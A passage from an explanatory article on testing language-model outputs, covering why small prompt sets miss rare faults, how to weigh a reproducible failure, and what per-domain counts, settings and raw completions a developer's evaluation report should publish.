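It isn't known whether OpenAI's own tests detected the gambling phrases before users did. According to ifanr, about six months passed between the first reports and the company's acknowledgement.

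### What a clean set of probes can support

A prompt test needs as much scrutiny as a perplexity score. The 40 locked prompts are two or three sentences long and involve no tools, while the request in the February log contained nearly 38,000 tokens and followed a series of tool calls. ChatGPT's titles come from a separate request, perhaps to a different model, so a test of ordinary replies would not include them. A model could therefore pass all 40 prompts and still produce all of these faults.

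A test can also miss a rare fault by chance. If the Codex bug had affected exactly 0.25% of sessions, a test of 400 independent sessions would have had a 37% chance of missing it. The same test would never catch harmful advice written in good English.

Finding a failure is often stronger evidence than not finding one. Suppose a tester is unsure whether a model fails 0.1% or 2% of the time, and the test is equivalent to 73 independent completions. Finding no failures is about four times as likely if the rate is 0.1% as if it is 2%. Finding at least one failure is about eleven times as likely if the rate is 2% as if it is 0.1%.

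How much a single failure matters depends on the claim:

| Claim | After 400 clean completions | After one reproducible failure |
|---|---|---|
| The model never answers a recipe prompt with code | Still unproven | False |
| It does so less than 1% of the time | Supported only if the completions are close to independent | Possibly true |
| It does so no more often than the original model | Unsupported without results from the original | Unsupported without results from the original |

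The failure has to be reproducible. For a model that samples at random, this means the failure recurs when the tester repeats the same prompt and settings enough times. Otherwise, a temporary server fault could have caused it. The tester in *Is ChatGPT hacked?* recorded a real failure, but once it stopped recurring, the tester could no longer show which part of the system had caused it.

### What to publish

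A useful report gives results for each domain, with counts and intervals beside the perplexity. For the two invented checkpoints compared earlier, the entry for French news might read as follows (the perplexities are also invented):

| French news, five prompts | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out articles | 12.0 | 12.1 |
| Off-type completions | 7 of 50 | 17 of 50 |
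| Rise in off-type rate (95% interval) | | 20 points (−3 to 43) |

A reader can see that perplexity barely moved, that failures more than doubled, and that five prompts are too few to be sure. A single score for the whole model would hide all three. A similar entry for a safety test would list refusals, harmful replies, off-type replies and unreadable replies separately.

The report should also identify the exact file, template and sampling settings. Singh and colleagues compared two companies' builds of Llama-3.2-1B that had identical perplexity at full precision. At the lowest precision, one lost 43.6% of its definitions and the other 61.1%, so a reader could not predict the result from the model's name alone.

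Finally, the developer should publish the raw completions with their labels. Some may need restricted access because they contain dangerous instructions, and the prompts can stay secret until the developer retires that set. Someone who thinks HTML tags around a good answer shouldn't count as a failure can then recalculate the rate without rerunning the model. Singh and colleagues released their models' outputs, including the sentence about taking a dirge through Europe, which their automatic scorer had counted as a success because it contained "dirge".
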